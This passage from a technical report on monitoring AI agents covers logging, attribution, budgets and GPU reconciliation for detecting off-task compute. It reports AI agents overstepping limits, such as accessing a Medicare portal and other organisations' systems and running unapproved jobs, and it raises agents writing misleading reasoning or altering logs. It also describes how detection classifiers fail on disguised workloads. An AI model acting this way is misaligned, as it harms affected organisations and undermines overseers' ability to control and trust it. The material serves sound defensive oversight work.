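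OpenAI then waited another 29 days to tell Australia. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2:42 a.m. on September 10, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there saw the email during a daily check on the afternoon of September 11, almost 36 hours later, and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. Services Australia notified the Australian Signals Directorate, a national cybersecurity agency, that same day, according to Bot Mutiny, but the Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator did not hear until nine days after the email.

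The interval from access to notification was just under 83 days. Bot Mutiny gives 84 because it takes the June date from UTC and the September date from Australian time. The difference is trivial here, but mixing time zones would matter more to someone matching alerts to tool calls, as ROME's developers did, because a ten-hour error would match an alert to the wrong session.

The agent had finished long before anyone knew about it, so it was too late to stop it. The case is evidence that stored traces can expose activity that every live monitor missed, but also that detection depends heavily on someone deciding to look. If the Hugging Face incident had not prompted a review, the June access might have stayed unnoticed in the records indefinitely. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the breach "might not have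 been discovered" if OpenAI had not emailed the agency.

Information Age reports that OpenAI was using around 7,000 GPUs to search about 50 petabytes of old records, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and that it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. The Straits Times adds that the review of agent testing goes back to November 2025. If the GPUs account for most of the cost, each GPU-hour costs about $3, so the agent in the earlier example, which used two extra GPUs around the clock, would waste $144 a day. A company may well pay for a search this expensive to learn whether its agents have broken into other people's systems, but it would not do so to find waste that small.

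A later case in New South Wales suggests that live monitoring can be much faster. Kwon told the inquiry on October 6 that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm if they use the internet in ways they should not. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he credited this monitoring with letting the company tell the state's government about another hack within 48 hours. It is unclear whether the 48 hours ran from the hack or from the alarm, and the evidence is one case described by the company that built the monitor. By then, OpenAI had also changed its policy to notify affected organisations before it fully understood an incident, so some of the improvement over 83 days came from deciding to notify sooner. An alarm on internet use would also miss an agent that used spare GPUs without going online.

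### A costly hour

In contrast to these slower cases, suppose an accounting agent gets stuck in a loop and makes 10,000 calls in an hour at $5 each, for a total of $50,000 (the numbers are invented). The agent is wasting resources on its assigned work, so this is not off-task use.

Joshua Armbrust's mining took about six months to cost his former employer a similar amount, and the two-GPU job in the earlier example would take almost a year. A limit on calls per minute or hourly spending could stop the accounting agent within minutes, because its rate is far above what an accounting task should need. The two GPUs cost about $6 an hour, so they would never trigger such a limit or the daily ceiling in that example.

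### Delays by first signal

The table separates the time before a signal reached anyone from the time people then took to recognise what it meant. For OpenAI's first message board, onset is the note of May 12 and recognition is July 20. Recognition times for that board all end on July 20, so later signals have shorter ones, which is not evidence that an outage is easier to interpret than a staff sighting. For the second board, onset is July 8. The Medicare access appears twice because OpenAI and Services Australia learned of it separately.

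| Signal | Case | Onset to signal | Signal to recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall alerts | ROME | Not published | Not published |
| Staff sighting, around May 26 | OpenAI, first board | 14 days | 55 days |
| Network-scan alert, June 27 | OpenAI, first board | 46 days | 23 days |
| Server outage, July 4 | OpenAI, first board | 53 days | 16 days |
| Account-activity alert, July 19 | OpenAI, second board | 11 days | 1 day |
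| Search of stored runs, by August 12 | Medicare portal, OpenAI | At most 54 days | Found and recognised together |
| Email from OpenAI, September 10 | Medicare portal, Services Australia | 83 days | 5 days |
| Real-time alarm on internet use | New South Wales | Not published | Not published; government told within 48 hours |

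## Which records to collect, and how to keep them trustworthy

Records such as firewall alerts first drew attention to the incidents above, but agent traces usually explained what had happened. An organisation would have missed most of those signals if it had kept only traces, and would have struggled to explain them from firewall and server logs alone.

### Seven kinds of record

The agent trace is the best evidence of purpose because it contains the assigned task and the exact commands the agent sent, so a reader can compare the two. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) describes auditing software that logs the complete text the model receives before each call, every tool call and every change to the agent's files. The software keeps its logging component hidden from the agent.

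A trace covers only what passes through the agent's own software, and its usefulness depends on what its designers chose to record. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, tested a monitor on traces that identified each browser click by a number and left out the text on the button. In two runs, the monitor skipped harmful clicks because the traces didn't show what the agent had clicked. Traces are also the largest records and the most likely to contain private information.

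A tool gateway is a server through which an organisation routes its agents' calls to models and tools. Its log covers many agents in one format and is kept outside the machines they run on, so it is a good place to count each agent's calls. The log doesn't include calls that bypass the gateway. Levine, Lejeail and Mooney report in *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents* that the monitoring company Datadog found agents sending requests directly to model providers, so an inventory based on gateway traffic would have missed them. Datadog sells the product that found these agents, so its account is weak evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere. A gateway log that keeps only names, sizes and times takes little storage, but one that keeps the content of every call grows nearly as large as the traces.

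The operating system can log each program that starts, the program that started it and the account it runs under. These logs include activity that never appears as a tool call. Levine and colleagues describe a test in which an add-on for a coding agent ran commands before the model had received any text. The model later refused to use the add-on, but a credential had already leaked. A log of the model's inputs and outputs would not have shown the commands. But operating-system logs are poor evidence of purpose, because a program called "train" could belong to any task. They are also long, and nearly every line is routine.

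Network records list connections, with addresses, times and volumes. As in the ROME case, they can reveal work that involves outside computers, even when encryption hides the content, but they reveal little about other work. Summaries of connections cost little to store, while full copies of the traffic are very expensive and would seldom help detect off-task computing.

Identity and access records show which credentials were issued, to whom, and where they were later used. If a credential for editing documentation is used on a GPU cluster, that is worth investigating. These logs are small, but they don't measure how much computing followed a login.

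The job scheduler's log and the GPU meters come closest to measuring off-task use directly. The log shows who requested a job, how many GPUs it received and when it started, and the meters show how busy each GPU was. The two records need to be matched, because the log doesn't distinguish a reserved but idle GPU from a busy one, and a meter reading alone doesn't show whose job was running. Even then, they don't show whether the job was part of the assigned task. Both consist of short rows of numbers, so an organisation can afford to keep them for years.

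Billing records can cover accounts that nobody remembered to monitor, as in Joshua Armbrust's case, and they cost almost nothing extra to keep because finance departments already store invoices for years. But bills often combine many users under one account, and an organisation's own GPUs produce no invoice.

The table uses invented assumptions to estimate the size of these records for the earlier example of 400 agents, 10,000 sessions a day and 1,000 GPUs.

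| Record | Assumption | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent traces | 5 MB per session | 50 GB | 18 TB |
| Operating system | 1,000 program starts per session, 500 bytes each | 5 GB | 1.8 TB |
| Tool gateway | 100 calls per session, 1 KB each | 1 GB | 365 GB |
| Network | 500 connections per session, 200 bytes each | 1 GB | 365 GB |
| GPU meters | One 100-byte reading per GPU per minute | 144 MB | 53 GB |
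| Identity and access | 10 entries per session, 500 bytes each | 50 MB | 18 GB |
| Billing | One 500-byte line per agent per hour | 5 MB | 2 GB |

A year of GPU readings takes up about as much space as one day of traces. Even the traces are affordable to store as plain files. At an assumed $0.02 per GB per month, storing a full year of them costs about $365 a month, and the two-GPU job in the example would waste that much in less than three days. Services that index logs for fast searching cost far more, as does paying people to read the logs.

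### One line in the trace, ten days on the meter

Suppose that at 14:07 on March 3 an agent submits a training job to the scheduler. The scheduler returns a job number in less than a second, leaving the agent free to continue, and the trace records the call in one line, marked as successful. The session ends at 14:52. The job keeps two GPUs busy for ten days, using 480 GPU-hours, but the trace still contains only that one line about the job.

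The duration of a tool call doesn't show how long a background job runs. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* describes the logs of an agent that handles incidents in its Azure cloud. The agent's software logs one event when a tool call starts and another when it ends, with a shared call number to pair them. The time between the two events is how long the agent waited for the command. If the command starts a background job, the agent waits only the second it takes the job to start, so the call would appear near the bottom of a list ranked by duration.

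Operators can fix this by attaching the session and task identifiers to the job itself. The software that submits jobs can add both identifiers before the scheduler accepts a job, and the scheduler can then copy them into every usage record. On a single Linux machine, an operator can place all of a session's programs in a control group, which is a set of programs whose resource use the system counts together. Programs they start later normally join the same group, and they stay in it after the program that launched them exits. In both cases, the surrounding software should supply the identifiers, because an agent that labels its own task may give the wrong label, even unintentionally.

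The scheduler also needs to write usage records while a job is running, not only when it finishes.

### Fields that make attribution possible

Attribution needs at least seven fields: agent, session, task, parent agent, credential, time and resource used. Here is an invented usage record for the job above, from two days after it started.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Time of record | 2026-03-05, 14:07 UTC |
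| Agent | build-agent-212 |
| Session | S-88413, ended 2026-03-03, 14:52 UTC |
| Task | T-5521, "Fix the failing tests in the payments library" |
| Parent agent | planner-014 |
| Credential | C-88413, valid for this session only |
| Resource used | Job 730915: 2 GPUs since 2026-03-03, 14:07 UTC; 96 GPU-hours so far |

A reader can see from this record that something may be wrong. Fixing tests in a payments library seldom requires two GPUs for two days, and the session that started the job ended 47 hours before the record. Without the task field, the record would describe an ordinary GPU job. There could still be a good explanation, such as a test suite that trains a fraud detector, and the reader can use the session number to find the trace and check.

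Recording the parent agent matters when agents delegate. In the earlier example, 48 agents each gave one GPU-hour a day to an outside project. If planner-014 had created all of them, adding up use by parent agent would show the total of 48 GPU-hours a day.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point to the World Wide Web Consortium's PROV data model as an existing vocabulary for such chains. PROV includes a relation for acting on someone else's behalf, and following it upwards from a tool call should lead to the person who asked for the work. They warn that agents in the middle of the chain may discard or summarise the original task. Passing down a fixed task number is therefore safer than relying on each agent's description of the task.

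Surapani and colleagues recommend logging the instruction behind an action, its authorisation, the tool's inputs and outputs, the chain of delegation, policy decisions and links to earlier steps. They don't list the amount of resources used, which is understandable because their review is about whether an agent is permitted to do something at all. But the amount is essential for detecting off-task use, because without it a ten-minute trial and a month of mining can produce the same log entry.

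Microsoft's logs come closer to linking resource use to tasks, because they record the tokens used in each model call and include a conversation number with every event. For an agent that handles incidents, each incident is a task, so an analyst should be able to use that number to link tokens to an incident. This would still miss any computing that a tool call started elsewhere.

### How shared credentials break attribution

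A service usually records the credential that comes with a request, so when an agent uses an engineer's credential, the service logs the request under the engineer's name. In an example from Levine and colleagues, an engineer's token accesses customer data, and the service's record doesn't show whether the engineer made the request or an agent made it during the engineer's session. They recommend logging three identities separately: the person or service that started the work, the agent that requested the action, and the account that the receiving service recognised.

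An account shared by many agents also makes off-task use harder to detect. In the running example, one agent's daily use has a standard deviation of 24 GPU-hours, and the off-task job adds 48 GPU-hours a day. If the agent has its own credential, the accumulated surplus reaches three standard deviations of accumulated use after 2.25 days. If 40 agents share one account and the scheduler records only the account, the standard deviation of their combined daily use is about 152 GPU-hours (24 × √40), and the same surplus takes 90 days to reach three standard deviations. The wait grows in proportion to the number of agents on the account, at least when their workloads are independent.

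Even after someone notices the surplus, they can't tell from the log which of the 40 agents sharing the credential caused it. The organisation can't withdraw the credential from one agent without cutting off the other 39, so staff may hesitate to act. OpenAI's responders faced a version of this problem in July, when they withdrew a login that many agents had shared.

Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. This suggests that complete attribution is unusual. They also infer that, if the survey is representative, about three-quarters of deployments lack this accountability. That goes too far, because an organisation that can't trace agents' actions in one environment may be able to do so in others.

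The straightforward remedy is to give each session its own credential, which expires when the session ends. If an agent acts for a person, its credential can name both. Some newer protocols also have each agent in a chain sign its part of the delegation, so that nobody can later deny having passed on authority. Surapani and colleagues point out that a signature proves only that the holder of a key delegated something, not that the person at the top of the chain intended the action that followed. The training job on March 3 could have a complete and valid chain of signatures and still be unrelated to payments.

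### What the common formats cover

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for the records software produces about its own operation. Its basic unit is the span, which records the start and end of one operation and usually links to the operation that caused it. The project is developing semantic conventions (agreed names for the fields in a span) for generative AI. If two agent frameworks use the same names, one query can cover both.

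OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines separate operations for creating an agent, invoking it and executing a tool. The fields include agent and conversation identifiers, which are required only where they apply or are available, and token counts, which are recommended. Recording messages is opt-in, so a default installation may record that a conversation took place and how large it was, but not its text.

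The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the generative-AI fields in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. According to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026), version 1.42.0 moved these fields to their own repository in June 2026. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that, as of August 21, the new repository had no official release and its contents were still labeled "Development".

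This instability can distort a long record of use. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry advises existing software not to switch to newer conventions by default, so two agents in the same organisation may use different names for this field. A query that looks only for the old name would show an agent's use falling to zero on the day of an upgrade, and any off-task use could disappear from the totals with it. Storing the version number with each record and rerunning important queries after every upgrade would guard against this.

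A larger gap is that the conventions don't record the assigned task. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* argues that they suit a developer who wants to know which software ran, but not an auditor who wants to know who authorised it and under what limits. That argument holds for off-task use, so an operator who adopts the conventions still has to add fields for the assigned task and the credential. Token counts don't make up for the missing fields, because an agent can start a month-long GPU job with a few dozen tokens.

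AgentTrace, the log format Zhang and colleagues use, divides an agent's activity into three surfaces. The operational surface records what the agent executed and the results, the cognitive surface its reasoning and plans, and the contextual surface the data it exchanged with outside resources. The cognitive surface could be especially useful for detecting off-task use, since one of OpenAI's agents wrote that it had "diverged" from its task. But Zhang and colleagues caution that a compromised agent may deliberately write misleading reasoning. Like the OpenTelemetry conventions, AgentTrace describes the agent's actions, so scheduler and meter records are still needed to show what resources those actions went on to use.

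### Keeping the records trustworthy

Logs are most useful if agents can't change or delete them. Zhang and colleagues keep theirs in a separate environment with append-only storage. Agents' software can send new records there, but agents can't read or edit existing ones. An agent could still act in ways that look innocent in the logs. Zhang and colleagues' tests assume that agents can't tamper with the logs, so their detection rates don't show how well the monitor would work if they could.

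A hash chain makes later changes visible. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character gives a different fingerprint. The fingerprint of each record covers the record's text and the previous fingerprint:

hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here rₙ is record number n, hₙ is its fingerprint and H is the hash function. If someone edits record 500, its fingerprint changes, and so does every fingerprint calculated after it. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find that it stops matching at record 500.

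Someone who controls the whole log could edit record 500 and then recalculate the fingerprints from there on. A separate system can prevent this by storing a copy of the latest fingerprint every hour, because rewriting any record more than an hour old would then contradict a stored copy. But the chain protects records only after they enter it, so a record that was false when it arrived still gets a valid fingerprint.

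A record that never arrives gets no fingerprint, so missing records need their own alerts. An idle agent and a broken recorder can look the same, because neither produces records. To tell them apart, each recorder can number its records and send a short signal every minute, even when nothing is happening. A gap in the numbers or a few missing signals then indicates a recording fault. Comparing counts from different systems also helps. If the gateway logged 5,210 calls in a day and the traces contain 5,180, someone should look for the other 30.

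Comparisons of this kind depend on synchronised clocks. If an agent makes a tool call every ten seconds and the firewall's clock is four minutes slow, each firewall alert will be matched to a call 24 places away from the right one. Synchronising every machine to a common time source and writing all times in UTC prevents most of these mismatches. Storing the time a record reached the log as well as the time of the event also helps, because a growing difference between them points to a faulty clock or a delayed transfer. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the timestamps for their analysis of OpenAI's agents and warned that these might contain small errors.

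They also found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. An organisation should therefore compare traces with records from systems that its agents could not change. If the scheduler logged a GPU job that is missing from the trace of the same session, at least one of the two records is wrong or incomplete. The systems must be independent. Two logs written by the same program on the same machine will share that program's faults, and anyone who takes over the machine may be able to change both. A GPU meter that a separate team runs from outside the agents' environment is a much better check. The organisation can also match the meter's totals to approved tasks, which is known as reconciliation.

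### How long to keep them

The retention period limits how far back an investigation can go. OpenAI recognised what its agents were doing on July 20, 69 days after the first known note on the message board. If it had kept its logs for only 30 days, the oldest would have dated from June 20. Investigators would have found the network-scan alert of June 27 but not the note of May 12, and might well have concluded that the problem began in late June. Logs kept for 90 days would have gone back to April 21 and missed the file that an agent wrote to the package server on April 20.

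The organisation therefore has to keep records for as long as the longest period of undetected activity it wants to be able to reconstruct, plus some time to investigate. It should also stop deleting records as soon as an investigation opens. Otherwise it will lose the earliest evidence day by day during the investigation.

An organisation doesn't need to keep all its records for the same length of time. It could keep GPU readings, scheduler logs, access records and bills for several years, since in the example they take up less than 100 GB a year. These would be enough to show when a large off-task job began, even long after its trace had gone. To find out why the agent started the job, someone would need the trace, or at least the command that launched it.

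Keeping only a sample of traces saves space but works badly for detecting sustained off-task use. If an organisation keeps a random 1% of its sessions, it has a 99% chance of losing the single line that started the two-GPU job. Surapani and colleagues suggest recording full detail for high-risk actions and summaries for low-risk ones. That rule may suit an agent that can transfer money, but it would discard the evidence of sustained off-task use first, because starting a training job on the company's own GPUs looks low-risk each time.

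A better way to save space is to store each version of a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) once and have each log record point to it. System prompts made up 69% of all input tokens in the traces Datadog analysed for a 2026 report, and the same instructions often recur from call to call, so this would cut much of the volume without losing any evidence.

### Full capture against privacy

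The stronger reason to limit traces is that a complete trace may include customers' personal data, confidential documents and details of an agent's credentials. Surapani and colleagues note that this makes the log a valuable target for attackers. When Datadog reviewed its own agents' traces, it found email addresses and other personal information in prompts and responses. Traces of agents that work for employees will also contain those employees' requests, so monitoring the agents can also expose what staff are doing.

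Logs need to include some content. Token counts and times can show that an agent has been busy, but a reader needs the task and the commands to judge whether the work was off-task. A reasonable compromise is to keep the seven attribution fields and the tool calls' inputs for every session, with passwords and keys masked before storage. The full text of conversations and retrieved documents can be deleted sooner, and only investigators with a recorded reason should be able to open it. Deleting this text sooner would lose some evidence, including reasoning in which an agent openly describes its change of purpose.

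Wang advises organisations to settle these questions, including who may retrieve the text and how long it is kept, before they turn on content capture. Without a policy, they will collect months of sensitive text before anyone decides whether to collect it.

### What the law and official guidance require

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26, in the version adopted in 2024, require the system's provider and the organisation using it to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July moved the start of the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for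 systems in listed areas of use, such as employment and education, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Few of the agents discussed so far would fall under these rules. Surapani and colleagues explain that even a system in a listed area can fall outside the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, does not materially influence a decision and does not profile people. An agent that ranks job applicants could well be covered, but one that writes software or runs experiments on a GPU cluster usually wouldn't be.

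Six months of logs would have been more than enough to establish when the problem at OpenAI began. But the Act sets out what logging must achieve, such as making a system's operation traceable, and leaves the design to the provider. It doesn't require records of GPU-hours per task, so a company could comply fully and still be unable to tell which agent had used two GPUs for ten days.

The *Guide to Computer Security Log Management* (2006), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives example retention periods of one to two weeks for low-impact systems, one to three months for moderate-impact systems and three to twelve months for high-impact ones. Private companies can choose whether to follow it. An organisation might class a research cluster as low-impact because a short outage there harms nobody outside the organisation. If it then followed the guide's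 example, it would delete the cluster's logs within two weeks, even though a cluster with spare GPUs is a likely place for off-task use to continue unnoticed.

NIST's cybersecurity centre has more recently asked how existing methods of identifying and authorising users should apply to AI agents. Surapani and colleagues report that the centre lists the integrity of audit trails among the gaps and calls for logs that agents cannot tamper with. Separate credentials for each session and append-only storage outside the agents' reach would do much to meet that request.

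## Matching resource use to assigned work

The hypothetical usage record for task T-5521, "Fix the failing tests in the payments library", showed two GPUs running for two days. A person reading this will suspect a problem, but a program can't do so from the title alone. An automatic check is possible only if someone writes down the task's expected resource use before the work starts.

### Stating the task

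Scientific computing centres already ask for something similar. Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, describe application processes in which researchers list the programs they expect to run. A task statement for an agent can be just as short. One for T-5521 might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Make the 14 failing tests pass without deleting any |
| Tools | Code editor, test runner, package installer, job scheduler |
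| Destinations | Payments code repository, internal package server |
| Expected compute | Up to 4 GPU-hours, for tests that train a small fraud detector |
| End date | 2026-03-03, 18:00 UTC |
| Owner | Head of the payments team |

The stated purpose should be a result that somebody can check, because "Improve the payments library" would cover almost anything, including a month of training. Software can compare the listed tools and destinations with the gateway and network logs. The end date exposes background work that continues after its session ends, however little computing it uses. When resource use doesn't match the assigned work, investigators can ask the owner, which could save days at the stage where OpenAI lost most of its time.

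The off-task job in the example started at 14:07 on two GPUs, so it passed 4 GPU-hours at 16:07. A running comparison with the budget could have flagged it then. But with 10,000 sessions a day, many tasks will exceed their budgets for harmless reasons, and one more overrun may not attract much attention.

### Setting a budget

The task's owner should set the budget, because the owner knows what the result is worth and is accountable for the cost. Owners often don't know how much computing a task needs, but they can look up what similar tasks used. *Energy-aware operation of HPC systems in Germany* (2024) describes a ready-made source of this data, the "job footprint", which summarises a job by the average or maximum of several measurements. If 90% of recent test-fixing tasks used less than 2 GPU-hours, a budget of 4 GPU-hours leaves room for a hard one.

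An agent can propose a budget for its task, since it may already have looked at the code, but it shouldn't be able to approve or raise that budget. Otherwise, an agent that had drifted off task into training a model could raise the budget to match its resource use, and comparing the two wouldn't reveal the off-task work.

Some tasks have no useful precedent for setting a budget. Finding out why a model's answers got worse after an update could take 20 GPU-hours or 2,000. A budget of 2,000 would leave room for weeks of off-task work, while a budget of 20 would probably cause a false alarm. The owner can instead approve the work in stages, with 50 GPU-hours at first and another 200 once the agent has reported its findings and what it wants to try next. Off-task work can then use up at most one stage's GPU-hours before someone has a reason to check. Each approval takes the owner's time, and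 an owner who has to approve a new stage every hour will soon stop reading the reports.

A budget of this kind is a figure to compare the agent's resource use against. Whether to also enforce it as a quota that stops the agent is a separate decision.

### Reconciling the meter with the tasks

Reconciliation applies the same comparison to the whole pool. The following steps use March 4, the first full day of the off-task job.

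1. Read the meter. The GPUs recorded 16,048 GPU-hours.

2. Assign each GPU-hour to a job. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) describes how to do this on a large academic cluster. Its researchers took readings from every GPU once a second and matched them to the scheduler's records by time and by which GPUs each job held.

3. Link each job to a task, using the task number attached to the job.

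4. Check the use against the task statement. Use counts as explained only if it falls within the task's budget and before its end date. On March 4, approved tasks account for 15,750 GPU-hours.

5. Subtract. The unexplained remainder is 298 GPU-hours.

6. Compare the remainder with its usual level. It averages 250 GPU-hours, with a standard deviation of 20, so March 4 is 48 GPU-hours or 2.4 standard deviations above normal.

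If the agents vary independently, the pool's daily total has a standard deviation of about 480 GPU-hours, so the same 48 GPU-hours are only 0.1 standard deviations. Most of that variation comes from approved tasks being larger or smaller than usual. Subtracting the GPU-hours those tasks use removes this part of the variation, which makes the off-task job about 24 times larger relative to what remains.

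The gain depends on subtracting what the approved tasks actually used. If an organisation subtracted their budgets instead, and the gap between budgeted and actual daily use had a standard deviation of 12 GPU-hours per agent, the total error across 400 agents would have a standard deviation of 240 GPU-hours (12 × √400). The off-task job would then amount to 0.2 standard deviations.

If the remainder follows a normal distribution, it will be at least 2.4 standard deviations too high on about three days a year when nothing is wrong. One such day justifies a closer look, and rules that combine several days can make the evidence much stronger. For the closer look, an analyst can sort the remainder by cause:

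| Cause | Usual GPU-hours | March 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs without a task number | 90 | 97 |
| Maintenance and hardware tests | 70 | 66 |
| GPUs that failed jobs left reserved | 60 | 52 |
| Use beyond a task's budget or end date | 30 | 83 |
| Total | 250 | 298 |

Nearly all of the surplus is in the last category, where T-5521 accounts for 48 of the 83 GPU-hours. The usual 250 is also worth investigating because it may already include older off-task work.

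Most GPU tools report utilisation as the share of time in which any program was running on the GPU, even if that program used a small part of the chip. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) describes monitoring on an 89-node university cluster, where a finer measure of activity revealed significant discrepancies in the usual figure. Either measure can work for reconciliation if the organisation uses the same one for the total and for the tasks. Reconciliation is harder when several users share a GPU. Virtualisation, the software layer that divides the GPU between them, hides low-level readings and can prevent attribution, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026).

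### When the off-task work is inside an approved job

Suppose another task has approval to train a model on 64 GPUs for a week, and its agent uses two of them to train something else. The job uses 1,536 GPU-hours a day either way. All of them count toward the approved task, so the remainder stays near 250. The assigned training may run about 3% slower, which few people would notice.

A generous budget has the same effect. If T-5521 had been approved for 500 GPU-hours and two weeks, the whole ten-day off-task job would have fit within those limits.

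In these cases an organisation needs evidence of what the GPUs are computing. It can get some without reading any code, because different programs load the hardware differently. *Minos* (2026) compares a GPU's power draw when it runs a language model with its power draw when it runs LSMS, a physics program. LSMS uses the GPU only to invert matrices and does the rest of its calculation on the CPU, so the GPU is nearly idle between bursts. A classifier can learn such patterns from past jobs and use them to sort new jobs by type.

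The most relevant recent test is in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), which aimed to let regulators tell whether a data centre is training AI models. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, reading nine built-in measurements once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and utilisation. Their classifier separated training from all other work with 98.2% accuracy. It caught 98.9% of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others.

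At that false alarm rate, the classifier would wrongly flag 306 jobs a day if each of the 10,000 daily sessions in the example ran one GPU job that wasn't training. An operator can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the classifier would then miss more training jobs.

Classifiers were less accurate on workloads unlike their training examples. Rahman and Tajdari tested deliberately disguised workloads, leaving one family at a time out of the training data. Average accuracy was 95.2% on the families made without knowledge of the classifier, but ranged from 43% to 87% on the hardest cases. Accuracy also depended on the hardware. Classifiers trained on one data-centre GPU worked on others more than 90% of the time, while those trained on consumer GPUs often fell below 50% on data-centre ones. An organisation that buys new GPUs should therefore retest its classifier before relying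 on it.

*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested a finer distinction, between training jobs, using 3,430 labelled jobs that trained 26 types of neural network. The best method identified the type 93% of the time from one minute of GPU readings, but only 82% of the time from the first minute of each job, possibly because most jobs begin by loading data in much the same way. A monitor should therefore wait until a job is well under way before classifying it. All 26 types were in the classifier's training data, so the result doesn't show how well it would identify a type it hadn't seen.

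The classifier in *CWD* (2022) was 93% accurate on the cloud workloads it was trained to recognize, but it labeled an unfamiliar program for Bayesian inference, a statistical method, as an AI benchmark every time. The two programs probably relied on similar Python software. A classifier without an "unknown" category assigns every workload to the nearest category it has, and for off-task work that may well be the assigned work.

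Jakobsche and Ciorba (2024), in *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification*, included such a category. They also asked whether a program resembles those normally run for the purpose of a particular allocation of computing time. Their method examines the program file, not its resource use. It calculates a fingerprint that changes only slightly when the file changes slightly, so a new version of a program still resembles the old one.

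Their collection held 5,333 files from 92 applications on a cluster at the University of Basel, and they kept some applications out of training. The classifier labelled 75% of the files from those applications as unknown, and 92% of the files it labelled unknown came from them. This is useful for a cluster whose users run established scientific programs, but the method can't distinguish between scripts run by the Python or bash interpreter. Agents write much of their code for these interpreters, so most of their work would look like the same program.

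Power readings can be taken without touching the monitored machines. Copos and Peisert put one sensor on the supply to a rack of 36 computers and tried to identify 12 benchmark programs from the current. They report precision (the share of identifications of a program that were correct) of up to 97%. The method did less well on some programs when others were running on the rack. They ran each program 50 times on the same input, whereas an agent's jobs may rarely repeat. A library of known patterns is most practical in the many scientific centres where 10 to 50 applications make up most of the workload.

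### Why mining is easier to recognise

Cryptocurrency mining leaves regular traces because it repeats one kind of calculation for as long as it runs and normally exchanges messages with a mining pool, a server that divides the work among many miners.

One source of evidence is the hardware performance counter, a register in the processor that counts events such as completed instructions. *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (2019) uses these counters, which add very little load. According to the paper, Bitcoin mining mostly burdens the processor, while Monero mining mostly burdens the memory. *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024) reviews work by Pott's team, which used counters to detect mining on ordinary processors with 96% accuracy. The counters weren't enough to detect mining on GPUs, but adding GPU temperature, fan speed, power and utilisation raised the detection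 rate there to 99.86%.

Network traffic can reveal cryptocurrency mining even when encryption hides its content. *CryptoCatch* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected traffic from miners of seven currencies. More than half of the packets were between 105 and 110 bytes long, compared with less than a tenth in normal traffic. A classifier based on packet sizes and timing reached an F1 score of 0.99, where F1 combines precision with the share of cases found and 1 is perfect. A second step contacts each suspected server and checks whether it responds like a mining pool. The paper reports that this cut false positives from an industry average of around 30% to below 5%.

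The score probably overstates how well the classifier would work in an ordinary office. About half of the packets in the test collection came from mining, while most real networks carry almost no mining traffic. The second step partly compensates for this, because a web server that happens to send packets of the right size won't respond like a mining pool. There is no equivalent check for off-task AI training, which doesn't need to contact any outside server.

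The newest study shows why high scores need this scrutiny. In *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection*, Chakravorty and Elsayed (2026) found no public dataset of mining in cloud systems, so they tested six standard methods on two collections of other attacks. On the first collection, accuracy was above 99.5% when they split the data at random, but 77% to 80% on the official test set, which includes attack types absent from training. On the second, five of the six methods caught about 97% of attacks, but roughly 57% of their alerts were false. The sixth had almost no false alerts but missed more than a quarter of the attacks. None of the data came from miners, so these results are evidence about testing methods, not about how often a mining detector fails.

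*The National Research Platform* (2025) reports that operators of a research cluster had used alerts about overloaded machines to find cryptocurrency miners, but the alerts often pointed to legitimate work. The operators switched to a tool that records each program's commands, their arguments and the program that launched it. Heavy use is normal on a research cluster, but legitimate work there almost never involves starting mining software.

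Off-task AI work resembles assigned work in both its load and its commands. An agent that trains its own model on a company's GPUs will probably use the same libraries, kind of network and commands as the assigned training. The two jobs differ in their data and purpose, which a power meter doesn't measure. Tang's classifier might correctly identify both as training the same type of network, which would make the off-task job look normal.

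Classification is still useful for checking the task statement. If a task is to summarise documents and its GPUs show the pattern of training, somebody should find out why, even though training is common elsewhere in the pool. The check is weaker for tasks that legitimately involve many kinds of computation. For example, *Let It Flow* describes a single run of ROME's training as generating text, executing programs in sandboxes, scoring the results and updating the model, so almost any pattern would match some part of the run. The owner of such a run could at least state the expected share of each stage. Earlier research cited in *Let It Flow* often put the stage in which the agent attempts tasks at roughly 70% of the total cost. If a run departs far from its expected shares, the agent's tool calls would be worth checking.

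### Deciding disputed cases

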